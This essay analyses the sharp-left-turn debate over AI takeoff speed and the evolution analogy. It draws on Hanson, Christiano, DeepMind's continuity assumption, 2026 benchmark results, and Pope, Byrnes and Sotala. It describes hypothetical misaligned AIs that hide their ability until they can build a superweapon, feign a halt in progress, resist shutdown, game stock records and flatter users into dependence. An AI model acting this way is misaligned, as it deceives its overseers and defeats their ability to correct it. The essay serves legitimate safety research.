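In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they shared. Hanson expected an AI revolution to take decades, like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention making others possible. Yudkowsky expected it to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one started counting.

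Hanson's best argument comes from research on innovation, which finds that most of the value usually lies in many small improvements. If AI is similar, no team will get far ahead by finding one large "lump" of progress, and powerful systems will appear in many places at about the same level. He acknowledges exceptions, such as nuclear weapons, but sees no sign that AI is one.

Yudkowsky later offered AlphaGo Zero as evidence against Hanson. This version of AlphaGo used none of what people had learned about Go, yet it quickly taught itself to play better than its predecessors, without redesigning itself. Hanson replied that one very large earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how often they happen, and that two large jumps in a row would have been better evidence.

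Hanson also suggested a test using citations. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, the results are spread out in much the same way in most fields. If machine learning advanced in unusually large lumps, a few of its papers should receive an unusually large share of the citations. He predicted that they would not, though he hadn't done the count. He also noted that the test would fail if researchers cited papers according to their rank among that year's advances, regardless of the size of the advance, because every field would then look alike.

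Paul Christiano took over the gradual side of the debate in 2018, but his "slow" takeoff is still fast by ordinary standards. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. According to Alexander, it now doubles about every 25 years, or grows roughly 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. Christiano still put the chance of an even faster takeoff at about one in three.

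His main argument is that if people can build something impressive, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and that version would have been impressive too. Guns, for example, began as poor rivals to the crossbow and improved over centuries. Companies are also looking hard for anything that makes AI more useful, so they are unlikely to miss a large, easy improvement for long.

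Yudkowsky answers that some inventions don't have a slightly worse version, since nobody had an almost-nuclear bomb before the first nuclear bomb. He adds that chimpanzees have about four times as many neurons as rhesus monkeys, and humans about four times as many as chimpanzees, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to do science or build machines, whereas AI companies are trying to make their products useful.

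Nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power because a chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out. Soares's attractor well is an argument that general reasoning has a similar threshold, so anyone who finds it convincing has a reason to reject the base rate for ordinary inventions.

Christiano's reply about chimpanzees also limits his own argument. He says features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time. Usefulness may well improve smoothly, because companies optimise their models for it. But no company is trying to sell a model that is good at resisting shutdown or deceiving its testers, so those abilities could improve much less smoothly.

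The two also disagree about whether self-improvement implies a sudden jump. Yudkowsky asks how quickly the density of computer hardware, which doubled about every year and a half, would double if the researchers thought a million times faster. Dividing by a million gives about 47 seconds. The real figure would be longer because factories and experiments would still take time, but nobody should expect it to remain a year and a half. Christiano accepts that AI research by AI will lead to runaway growth, but denies that this implies a jump, because AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it.

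Even if Christiano is right about the underlying progress, people may not see much of it. Yudkowsky points out that regulation can keep useful systems off the market, so AI might be able to drive cars for years without much effect on the economy. A capable system might also hide its ability. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose IQ is now 200 and doubles every six months. If it needs an IQ of 800 to build a superweapon, its best strategy is to seem harmless for a year. Its ability would grow smoothly during that year, but everyone else would see nothing alarming until the disaster.

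### DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), adopts a version of the gradual view. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. Krakovna and Varma worked on both this plan and the DeepMind version of the sharp left turn.

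The assumption limits jumps relative to these inputs, but not speed in calendar time. Suppose general capability rises by one point for every 1,000 years of research work. A company with 1,000 researchers gains a point a year. If it then runs AI systems that do the work of 50,000 researchers, it gains about a point a week. This is a jump in calendar time, but each point still takes 1,000 years of work. Shah and colleagues accept that automated research could well cause a large jump in calendar time, and argue that their assumption would still hold.

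Several parts of the plan depend on it:

- **Learning by testing.** Researchers try a safety method on today's systems, find out where it fails, and improve it before the next systems arrive. This works only if the next systems are reasonably similar.
- **Limited preparation.** The methods have to work for the abilities that developers can foresee over the next few increases in scale, not for arbitrarily capable systems.
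- **Protections built in advance.** If developers can forecast when a model will be able to attack computer networks or copy itself out of the company's servers, they can improve monitoring and security before then.

Shah and colleagues think their plan would very likely have missed some major problem if a single step took the world from chatbots to an AI that made all human economic activity obsolete. Monitoring and access controls would still be in place, but developers would have designed and tested them for a much weaker system. Preparing for any possible increase in capability at any time would take too many resources.

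The plan can work despite some surprises, as long as they are not too large, too frequent or too general. A model must not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. Surprises must be rare enough for developers to deal with each one with reasonable effort. A sudden improvement must also be confined to a narrow ability, because the model's other weaknesses will then limit what it can do in the real world. A sharp left turn in which all capabilities generalised at once, as in the DeepMind group's optional Claim 1a, would break the last condition.

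Shah and colleagues offer four kinds of evidence, of varying strength.

**Large jumps are rare when many people work on a problem.** Researchers divide the problem into parts. If all the parts are necessary, a breakthrough in one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the parts are alternatives, total progress is the sum of many contributions, and their ups and downs partly cancel out. Grace and colleagues found several advances that each equaled more than a century of earlier progress on at least one measure, but only after searching very widely.

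Bottlenecks can also lead to sudden jumps. In a capability overhang, a breakthrough in the one missing skill makes all the others usable. Christiano would reply that companies can see the bottleneck and will have been working on it. That reply is good for abilities that customers want but weaker for situational awareness, which developers may not be trying to improve.

**Broad measures rise smoothly.** Owen predicted average scores on two large collections of tests from models with a tenth of the computing power. The predictions were off by up to 20 percentage points, a wide margin for a forecast meant to tell a company when to be ready. Gadre and colleagues did much better, predicting the average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point with a twentieth of the computing power.

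**Dramatic jumps on single tasks are uncommon.** Most reported jumps are smaller than 50 percentage points. Shah and colleagues found only a few in which a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90%, and the two they describe involved a roughly tenfold or greater increase in computing power. Like CSET, they warn that it may be obvious only in hindsight which measure would have shown smoother progress.

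**Proposed causes of a future jump seem unlikely.** The cause they take most seriously is a threshold effect, in which some level of coherent reasoning unlocks many abilities "all at once". This is close to Soares's attractor well. They answer that many other fields also have thresholds, yet large jumps in those fields are still rare. This repeats the base-rate argument, so it adds little for someone who thinks intelligence is an exception to the base rate.

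Overall, they consider the evidence "relatively robust", but say that a completely new approach to AI would force them to rethink the plan. This matters because Byrnes thinks open-ended learning might come from a major new algorithm.

### One test and an index

Results from 2026 show that scores on a single test can change very differently from a broad measure. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of simple games in which a player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. People solved all 135 games without instructions, according to The Decoder. The best AI model scored 0.50% in March. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

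The best score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many tests into one scale, kept rising at roughly 14 to 16 points a year. At that rate, it would have gained only 7 or 8 points in the six months when scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to 62.7%.

Part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores may have come from people learning how to use the models. In July, OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official harness, the software that passes a game to a model and sends back its moves. This harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company tripled the same model's score by keeping that reasoning and summarising older material.

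The harness mattered for Astra too. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard harness, which carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, from one that preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the second harness. A company that had tested Astra only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated it. Shah and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which someone outside a company finds a better way to use a model already on sale, and its users suddenly gain abilities that nobody has tested for safety.

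The index was still close to its trend, which suggests that the improvement on ARC-AGI-3 was fairly narrow. This fits approximate continuity but doesn't test it directly, because the index's trend is a rate per year and the assumption is about computing power, data and research effort. Companies often don't publish how much of these they used for a model.

The next record was further from the trend. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, against 169 for Astra. Astra had come out just over two months earlier, so the usual rate would have added about three points instead of five. The extra two points equal less than two months of progress on AI Impacts' measure. They are also fewer than the three points by which Astra's score changed after Lee gave it as 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks,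 but not on software engineering*, before Epoch changed its statistical method. Bogaart and colleagues say that AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but that this result is "just one data point".

A broad measure of capability can rise smoothly even when one important ability jumps. In a simple average of 40 tests, a rise of 60 points on one test adds only 1.5 points to the average. Epoch's index is more complicated than an average, but it also combines a model's strengths and weaknesses into one score. Lee found that Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 overall (166 to 164) but lower on software engineering (164 to 167). If the dangerous ability were writing software to break into computers, anyone relying on the overall score would pick the wrong model as the more dangerous one.

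A capability index doesn't measure alignment either. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it extremely good at hard problems but bad at working out what its users want, and says it seems "pretty misaligned" to him. This is one writer's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, but if he is right, the model's scores on hard problems would not reveal the misalignment.

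### How long a smooth transition leaves people to respond

The argument for a sharp left turn does not need a sudden jump in general capability. It needs the old alignment methods to fail, and it needs people to run out of time before they have new ones. Let R be the time people need to develop, test and introduce new methods. Let T be the time between the failure of the old methods and the point at which nobody can correct the system any more. If people start work only when the old methods fail, and nobody slows the transition, the danger requires that

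R > T.

In a true jump, the time available to respond (T) is zero, so any response comes too late. But even when progress is perfectly smooth, T can be shorter than the time a response takes (R).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's AI gains 5 points of general capability every month. The company's alignment methods work until the AI reaches 100 points, and at 160 it can stop anyone from correcting it. T, the time between those two points, is therefore 60 ÷ 5, or 12 months. If new methods take 18 months to develop after the old ones fail, they arrive six months too late, even though the AI's capability grew at a constant rate.

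The table shows how the result changes with what the company does.

| What happens | Months needed | Months available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company starts work when its methods fail | 18 | 12 | 6 months late |
| It starts 8 months earlier | 18 | 20 | 2 months to spare |
| It doesn't notice the failure until the AI reaches 120 points | 18 | 8 | 10 months late |
| It pauses development for 8 months at 130 points | 18 | 20 | 2 months to spare |
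| AI makes both capability research and alignment research three times as fast | 6 | 4 | 2 months late |

Shah and colleagues want AI to speed up safety research if it speeds up everything else. Equal acceleration may not be enough. In the illustration, it shortens the delay, but the new methods still arrive after the AI has passed 160 points. For them to arrive in time, AI would have to speed up alignment research at least one and a half times as much as capability research.

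Kulveit's essay argues that smooth progress can help with safety. He distinguishes a true cliff in capability from a slope so steep that it looks like a cliff from a distance. On a slope, there are intermediate systems, such as an AI that tries to deceive people but is bad at it. Developers can test for deception throughout training, study the clumsy attempts and stop if the results get worse quickly. They probably also get more than one try at alignment.

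But he adds that "continuity does not imply safety". People might align each system almost perfectly and still end up powerless in a world they no longer understand.

A commenter asked Kulveit how a true jump differed in practice from an AI improving smoothly from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. He replied that developers could still stop the training partway through if their monitoring was fast enough. Another commenter objected that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at around human level. Smooth improvement therefore gives developers a chance to stop in time only if their measurements track the AI's true ability.

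Kulveit lists 13 points in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that he thinks depend heavily on discontinuity. The first commenter disagreed about several of them, arguing that even if progress is slow, at some point an AI will first become able to kill everyone, and developers can't safely train it in situations where it could do so. If this is right, even a small step in capability can produce the kind of distribution shift that Yudkowsky described, in which a system gains new options.

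In *takes on takeoff*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao lists reasons to worry about discontinuities. His main reason is that methods that worked before one may stop working after it. He describes two ways this could happen as models grow. A new kind of thinking could suddenly start to work inside the model, or the model's thinking could stay much the same but pass a threshold at which its behaviour changes. The second would break some alignment methods, but researchers might find others that rely on whatever stayed the same. R could then be much shorter, even if the change in behaviour was just as sudden.

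A true jump would simplify the argument for danger, because it would leave no time to respond however well people were organised. Without one, the argument also depends on how quickly researchers work and whether companies are willing to stop. The commenter who proposed the 24-hour case expected the transition to take a year or two. He thought people would waste that time, because the problems would be hard and competition would rule out a pause, but he did not think the same of a 30-year transition. Kulveit thought there was a decent chance that people would stop AI development at around human level, perhaps because a smaller accident had already frightened them.

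There is now a little evidence about whether a company will hold back. Live Science reports that OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 because of safety concerns, despite strong competition. But GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by late November, and a company that holds back a release can still train more capable models.

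## Whether human evolution is evidence for a sharp left turn

Nobody has seen an AI system go through a sharp left turn, so people who predict one often point to human evolution, where they think something similar happened. They draw two inferences from the comparison, one about capabilities and one about goals.

The inference about capabilities starts from how abruptly human abilities grew. Animals had lived on land for hundreds of millions of years before one species of ape began farming. Roughly ten thousand years later, with much the same brain, that species had nuclear weapons. If natural selection could produce such a leap without foresight, gradient descent might too. This supports Soares's premise that an AI system will at some point master fields far outside its training. It also somewhat supports his idea of an attractor well, which is that many kinds of training lead to good general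 reasoning.

Soares calls the inference about goals his central analogy. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness, but the apes that carried them ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good. In their surroundings, that was enough to spread their genes. Their descendants became clever enough to work out what spreads genes, but they did not make spreading them their aim, and even invented condoms. This supports Soares's premise that nothing pulls a system's goals towards the intended ones as strongly as good reasoning pulls its abilities upwards. Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a chapter that *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* identifies as their main case against alignment by gradient descent.

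Either inference could hold without the other. An AI's abilities might improve suddenly while its goals stayed as its developers intended, or its goals might drift even if its abilities improved slowly. Neither supports Soares's premise that a capable system will resist shutdown, because early humans had no operators trying to switch them off.

### Pope's explanation of the human leap

Quintin Pope accepts that humans went through a sharp left turn. In a 2023 essay that won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, he argued that it happened for a reason that doesn't apply to AI:

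1. An animal learns throughout its life. If its brain makes two small adjustments a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Evolution takes one step in that time.
2. When the animal dies, almost everything it learned is lost. Its offspring inherit its genes and have to learn the rest again.
3. Culture allowed people to pass on some of what they had learned. Even if only one part in 10,000 survived each generation, Pope estimates that culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.
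4. Individual brains had been improving gradually all along. The sudden change came when their learning began to accumulate.
5. AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers don't run billions of steps of learning, delete the result and then adjust the design slightly. They put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep what it produces.

Developers usually train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that this wastes comparatively little because each leading model uses far more computation than the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier models together used only about a ninth as much as the newest one. Recovering all of that computation would add about 11%, compared with the 100,000-fold increase he attributes to culture.

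Pope says that to repeat the human leap for the same reason it happened, a developer would have to build a learner whose objective doesn't include human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process that designed it, and let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps. The company's cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about the safety of their own cars from this.

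Pope still thinks AI could progress very quickly, in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress would accelerate sharply around the time they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out their own training data, for instance by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He considers the second riskier, because a model's values depend more on its data than on its design. But he expects neither to cause as large a jump as culture did, and he notes that developers can already experiment with early forms of both. He also expects most alignment techniques to keep working.

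### Whether culture only removed a bottleneck

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz (2023) argues that the two routes Pope allows look much like culture. An AI that helps to train better AIs resembles people working out how to teach other people, and an AI that seeks out training data resembles parents choosing what their children should learn. He adds that progress could speed up enormously even if AI took over research one task at a time. Farming societies lasted for millennia, industrial ones for centuries and the information age for decades, so he would count a transition that took a few years as sharp.

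He also thinks Pope's conditions are too strict, because a learner only has to be powerful enough that the process meant to control it fails. It doesn't have to be billions of times more powerful than that process, and nobody has to create it deliberately. Biological fitness, for instance, has always limited culture. Monastic movements could grow only so large because their members had no children. But this limit has weakened as culture has started to change faster than human generations pass.

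In a comment on Mowshowitz's response, Pope answered that a sharp left turn requires existing alignment to break down as well as rapid progress. He rated the resemblance to culture as low for AI research and moderate for data gathering, but said resemblance is the wrong test because two processes can share causes that play different roles in each. For example, more optimisation speeds up progress in both evolution and AI, but in AI this is only a reason to expect the current trend to continue.

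Pope and Mowshowitz agree more about speed than their tone suggests, since Pope never ruled out rapid progress. Mowshowitz's better point is that if a learner can escape control without a billionfold advantage, showing that no AI has such an advantage doesn't show that developers will stay in control.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from AI training for us to draw detailed lessons from it, but he thinks Pope has explained only part of the leap in human capabilities. He says Pope focuses on how people pass ideas to each other and leaves out how they select and accumulate those ideas, which open-ended learning also requires. On Pope's account, language models have no great leap left to make because they already absorb huge quantities of ideas. Byrnes replies that they still can't select and accumulate ideas by themselves.

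If everyone in a town copied everyone else's notebooks but nobody crossed out mistakes, the notebooks would get longer without becoming much more reliable. The young of many animal species also learn by copying adults, yet none of those species has developed science. This suggests that they lacked something besides transmission, although Pope could reply that animals transmit far too little for the comparison to be fair.

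Byrnes also denies that the human leap was a single event. He expects the next 100,000 years to bring even more surprising changes than the last, because people are still generating, selecting and building on ideas. This doesn't refute Pope's argument, since removing a bottleneck once could leave progress permanently faster. But it means an AI that gained the same abilities might keep changing long after the transition.

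Pope's fifth step is also more convincing when applied to training than to what models learn in use. A model usually loses what it works out in a conversation when the conversation ends, which is close to the situation of Pope's animals. How much progress developers could make by preserving these discoveries depends on how many are worth keeping, and a large share may only repeat what people already know.

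### Whether people failed at fitness

The inference about goals depends on a view of evolution that Yudkowsky set out long before the debate about sharp left turns. *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* explains that the human sense of taste suited a world of near-starvation, apples and roast rabbit, and that people now use it in a world of cheap chocolate. They act on desires that used to raise their fitness, without calculating whether those desires still do.

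Soares defends this view in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a follow-up to his original essay. He asks readers to imagine being offered a procedure that would replace their enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that does the same job for their fitness, only better. If losing the enjoyment made them less attractive to potential partners, the procedure would compensate for that too. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares expects most people to refuse. He also asks whether they would agree to die and be replaced by something that spread their genes as efficiently as possible.

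Another of his tests is less convincing. He asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children moved to silicon and no longer had genomes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that evolution works on units of heredity, which need not be DNA, so silicon children who inherited their parents' traits might still count as an evolutionary success. The objection doesn't affect the other two tests, and it would be strange to say that someone who refused both offers was aiming at fitness.

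Soares considers it uncontroversial that people trade fitness off against other things. His more controversial claim is that if an AI cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness, the future would not be very good. He argues that a small mismatch between two goals tends to grow as a system pursues its own goal harder and finds more extreme ways to achieve it. People love their children, for example, but if technology offered enough new options, acting on that love could stop spreading their genes at all.

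In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) argues that Soares should judge the result rather than the design. He estimates that humans have over 10,000 times as many copies of their genes as a typical great ape species. He also notes that archaeologists have found no ruins left by earlier intelligent species that stopped reproducing. He would expect some if intelligence usually turned a species against its own reproduction.

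Commenters under the essay replied that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, not large populations. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Kaj Sotala, 2023) gives an example. Some bushes evolve trunks, which let them shade and kill their neighbours, so trees replace bushes. Once there are only trees, they shade each other and spend energy on trunks that they could have spent on fruit. Each plant now has fewer offspring than the bushes had, even though selection favoured trunks throughout.

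People do badly by the relative measure. Many choose to have far fewer children than they know they could. Byrnes remarks that if people wanted to maximise their fitness, they would offer their life savings for the chance to be a sperm donor. Cannell answers that the exact measure makes no difference to his argument as long as humans don't score zero, which would mean extinction. That is a reasonable reply to the claim that evolution failed completely, but an AI developer would hardly call a system aligned just because some of what people valued had survived.

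In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace of AI Impacts suggests that natural selection in the broadest sense favours whatever goes on existing, whether genes, ideas or tools. She thinks people might spread to other galaxies, guided by urges that suited the world of 200,000 BC. She considers this surprisingly successful, though she also sees a large chance that humanity will destroy itself.

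One commenter objected that selection can favour individuals who are driving their own group to extinction, so it does not favour the group's existence. Another argued, more relevantly for AI, that surviving and gaining resources are useful for almost any goal, so it isn't surprising that people try to do both. The human case, if it is a guide, suggests that advanced AI will be good at surviving, which would not reassure people who wanted it to do something else.

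Sotala thinks people could not have failed at fitness, because fitness was never a target. He imagines someone breeding 100 moths for light colour. The gene for lightness rises from 60% of the population's colour genes to 67.5% in one generation. Each light gene leaves 45 copies on average, and each dark gene leaves 32.5. These averages are the two genes' fitness. They measure how strongly the breeder is favouring lightness, but the breeder's target is light colour, not fitness.

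Sotala argues that natural selection works in the same way, except that what it favours keeps changing. In industrial England, soot made dark moths harder for birds to see, so dark moths became common. When the air got cleaner, light moths took over again. In people, selection favoured many particular desires, including those for sex and children, and people still have them. In one 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them.

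Contraception is also a poor example of a sudden break, because people controlled family size long before it. Sotala cites a study of the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers generally have fewer children than farmers, for whom children are useful workers. The modern preference for small families may therefore be an old response to circumstances. He concludes that human history is weak evidence that an AI would keep the values it was trained to have, especially if its developers always trained it towards the same thing.

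A commenter replied that breeding differs from selection in the wild. A breeder picks a colour, and fitness follows from that choice. In the wild, colour matters only because it affects survival and reproduction, so it makes sense to call survival and reproduction the target. The commenter added that the worry about goals is that old desires have new consequences, which doesn't require people to acquire new desires.

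In reply, Sotala separated two versions of the argument. In the weaker one, a system that behaves well in one setting may drift by some unknown amount in another. In the stronger one, it will drift so far that its original purpose is unrecognisable. He accepted the weaker version but thought human history didn't support the stronger one. The commenter thought the weaker version was enough, so by the end they disagreed mainly about how far a system would drift.

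The CoinRun agent weakens Sotala's case for optimism. Its reward never changed during training, and by his standard it kept doing what training had favoured, but it still ran past the coin.

### What counts as success

Much of this dispute comes from people measuring different things and calling each of them alignment.

| Measure of success | How humans do | What the same measure would mean for an AI |
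|---|---|---|
| The species is numerous (Cannell) | Extremely well | The world contains a lot of what its developers valued |
| The species goes on existing (Grace) | Well so far | The AI goes on existing |
| Each person spreads their genes as widely as they can (Cannell's commenters) | Badly | The AI does as much as it can for its developers' goal |
| People aim at fitness itself (Soares) | Hardly anyone does | The AI wants what its developers intended |
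| People keep the desires that selection favoured (Sotala) | Fairly well | The AI keeps the habits its training rewarded |

This debate judges alignment by whether an AI aims at what its developers intend. Humans do badly on the equivalent test, whether they aim at what evolution intended, though the comparison is awkward because evolution has no intentions. Soares agrees that evolution can't want anything, but says this doesn't make matters any better. An AI might likewise conclude that people's wishes are too confused to count as clear goals, and it might not care about those wishes even if they were clear.

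Pope also objects that each human brain learns afresh from its own surroundings, so modern people are not ancient people moved to a new environment. Someone who grows up with ice cream and video games is therefore the product of a new training run, not an old system that failed in a new situation. Mowshowitz accepts this description but finds it worrying, because if a system's goals depend so heavily on the details of its training, developers who keep changing their data and methods should expect the goals to change too.

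This objection limits what contraception can show about a finished AI model in a new situation. It is less of a problem for the comparison with an AI that keeps learning, because that AI would also form new preferences from new experience.

### A designer who leaves for 100,000 years

To avoid these problems, Byrnes replaces evolution with a fictional designer named Ev, a demigod who creates humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them brains that can learn, and innate drives that, for example, make injuries painful and sugary food pleasant. She tests her design on groups of people in Africa and adjusts it until they behave as she hoped, then leaves and comes back in 2025.

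People still have many of the drives they evolved with, but they now act on them in new ways. Humans evolved to enjoy novelty and beauty because this led them to explore the land around them, and some now stay indoors and explore imaginary landscapes in video games. Others use drugs to change traits they dislike, taking Ozempic to reduce their appetite or Adderall to improve their attention span. Humans didn't evolve to have genetic fitness as an explicit goal. This did little harm to their fitness in ancestral environments, but it matters much more now that people can remake their surroundings.

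In this analogy, Ev stands for the programmers of an AI, the drives for the rewards they choose, and a person's lifetime of learning for the AI's training. Ev's long absence stands for a period in which AI systems work things out without detailed human approval.

The story fixes several problems with the evolution analogy. Ev designs the learning process once and doesn't delete billions of learners between adjustments, so her design doesn't depend on Pope's bottleneck. She has intentions, so we can ask whether people turned out as she meant. People also cause the distribution shift themselves by inventing things that give them new options, as an AI with open-ended learning would.

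Byrnes claims that Ev would be surprised, not that she would be disappointed. If people replaced their DNA with some artificial molecule, whether she would be disappointed would depend on whether she had wanted DNA in particular, and readers can decide that for themselves because she is fictional. Byrnes's claim is easier to defend than a claim that evolution failed, but it is weaker, because some surprises are pleasant.

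He does see one pattern in the surprises. Ice cream, social media and fentanyl all satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's tests, although many people avoid them. If AI systems followed the same pattern, their behaviour would drift towards whatever satisfied their own rewards most directly, even if that behaviour was no longer useful to people.

A reader objected that Ev gave people only a few crude desires, while language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and works of philosophy. This difference should make a model's picture of human wishes much more detailed than anything Ev supplied. Byrnes answers that knowing what people want doesn't guarantee that a system will keep wanting it after it discovers many new ideas and options.

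A more serious objection is that Ev was away the whole time, while developers can supervise their systems. Byrnes thinks testing before release would not have helped her enough. He has seen a lot of human behaviour and can observe his own mind, but he is still very unsure what future humanity will be like. He accepts that supervision during use is a much bigger difference. If Ev had come back every ten years, she might have noticed the first sugar plantations and adjusted people's taste for sweetness.

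This helps less the faster the systems change between inspections. Suppose AI systems do a hundred years' worth of research in one year. A developer who reviews them once a month would then miss about eight years' worth of research between reviews. The developer also has to understand what the systems have discovered, and people can do that today largely because they take part in the work. Byrnes expects developers to build systems that don't need people to take part.

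Ev would also have to be able to act on what she found. Soares says people would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food. Ev could have overruled her creations more easily if she had returned when they had only spears than if she had arrived in 2025. Supervision is therefore a good reply to the story as Byrnes tells it, if it starts early and the systems still accept correction.

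### How much one case can carry

Mowshowitz tested whether evolution is evidence by imagining a different history. If civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their fitness, a sharp left turn in AI would surely seem less likely. The actual history should therefore make it seem more likely. Pope replied that the imagined history is almost impossible given what he believes about how learning works, so he learns little from it.

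He also expressed the disagreement about capabilities in terms of probability. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that powerful learning processes generally produce sharp left turns, and is certain that such a tendency would have produced one in humans. The less likely the human leap was without that tendency, the more it should raise the estimate. Pope thinks the leap was almost certain anyway, because culture explains it, so the estimate should stay at 20%. It would rise to 33% if the leap had a 50% chance without the tendency, and to 71% if it had a 10% chance.

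Pope's explanation is good enough to rule out the lowest of these chances for most readers, though Byrnes's criticism suggests that it is incomplete. There is also a selection effect, because only a species that has developed science can discuss its own evolution, so anyone who asks this question will find a great rise in ability in their past. But the rise didn't have to be so fast, so its speed is the part that still counts as evidence. A modest increase, from 20% to perhaps 30%, seems more reasonable than no change or near certainty.

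The analogy would deserve more weight if it had predicted other things about AI. A comment under *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some parallels. For example, bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics lose out to ordinary strains when no antibiotics are present. Similarly, training a model to withstand deliberate attacks usually makes it worse at its ordinary work. Since researchers already knew how such models behave, these parallels are weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the AI company Mechanize, objects that they trust the link between evolution and gradient descent over direct evidence from today's models.

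As evidence about goals, the human case shows that a process can produce useful behaviour in creatures that don't share its apparent aim, and that the difference may become obvious only when they gain new options. It doesn't show how often this happens or how far behaviour usually drifts. The CoinRun agent already demonstrated the possibility in a real AI system. Nobody can rerun human evolution with different drives, but the experimenters could change the agent's training to see what difference that made.

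## Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Without the comparison to evolution, the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment depends on arguments about how training works and on experiments with real models.

The claim can mean two things. A system might acquire the motive its developers intended and then lose it in new situations, like a cashier who is honest until someone offers a large enough bribe. Or it might never acquire that motive, only habits that looked the same during training, like a cashier who was honest only because there was a camera over the till. In both cases the employer sees good behaviour followed by theft, and researchers can't tell the two apart in most experiments on AI either.

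### How training corrects beliefs and goals

Soares hardly defended his premise that nothing pulls a system towards the right goals as strongly as good reasoning pulls its abilities upwards. The fullest defence is Yudkowsky's, in MIRI's list. It has roughly five steps:

1. A false belief leads to wrong predictions and failed plans in almost any situation where the belief matters.
2. Training corrects such errors, and the corrections fit together, because there is more or less one right answer to the question of what the world is like.
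3. A wrong goal lowers a system's score only where it leads to different behaviour from the intended goal, and only if training includes those situations.
4. Many different goals are consistent and fit the training equally well, so nothing singles out the intended one.
5. When a system starts to generalise far beyond its training, its accuracy therefore goes with it, but its good behaviour may not.

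Suppose a company trains an AI to manage warehouses. If the AI believes a shelf with a 300-kilogram limit can hold 500, shelves will collapse in every warehouse it runs. But suppose its goal is to make the stock records look right, when the company wanted it to keep the right stock. As long as the AI can't alter the records, both goals earn the same score. The wrong goal causes no visible failure, so the company discovers it only when the AI gains access to the records.

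Yudkowsky also doubts that training tests a system's goals well, even where it does test them. The test is usually a person's judgement, and people make systematic mistakes, so a system that learns from their ratings learns the mistakes too. Some answers get a high rating because they fool the rater. As an example, he says nobody knows how to score a webcam's picture in a way that guarantees everything outside the picture is fine.

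The first step is too strong if it means that the world corrects every false belief. A wrong theory of ethics, or a wrong forecast of how a war would end, may never be clearly tested. The contrast between beliefs and goals is therefore one of degree. It is sharpest in fields like engineering and programming, where mistakes show up quickly and a dangerous system would need to be skilled.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at Goodfire AI, extends the argument to what happens after training. It describes a hypothetical model that has learned from flawed data to expect the answer to any problem involving logarithms to start with a 2. When the model later uses such an answer to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong. The model needs a correct answer for its own purposes, so it finds the error and stops relying on that expectation, without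 being retrained.

The essay then imagines a model whose developers tried to teach it to be nice. Flattery sometimes earned a better score, so the model learned to value seeming nice and making people psychologically dependent on it. It might notice its desire to make people dependent and decide to get rid of it. But it would decide using the desires it already has, and it might equally get rid of the niceness. No failure in the outside world, like the bridge's, would show it which desire was the mistake.

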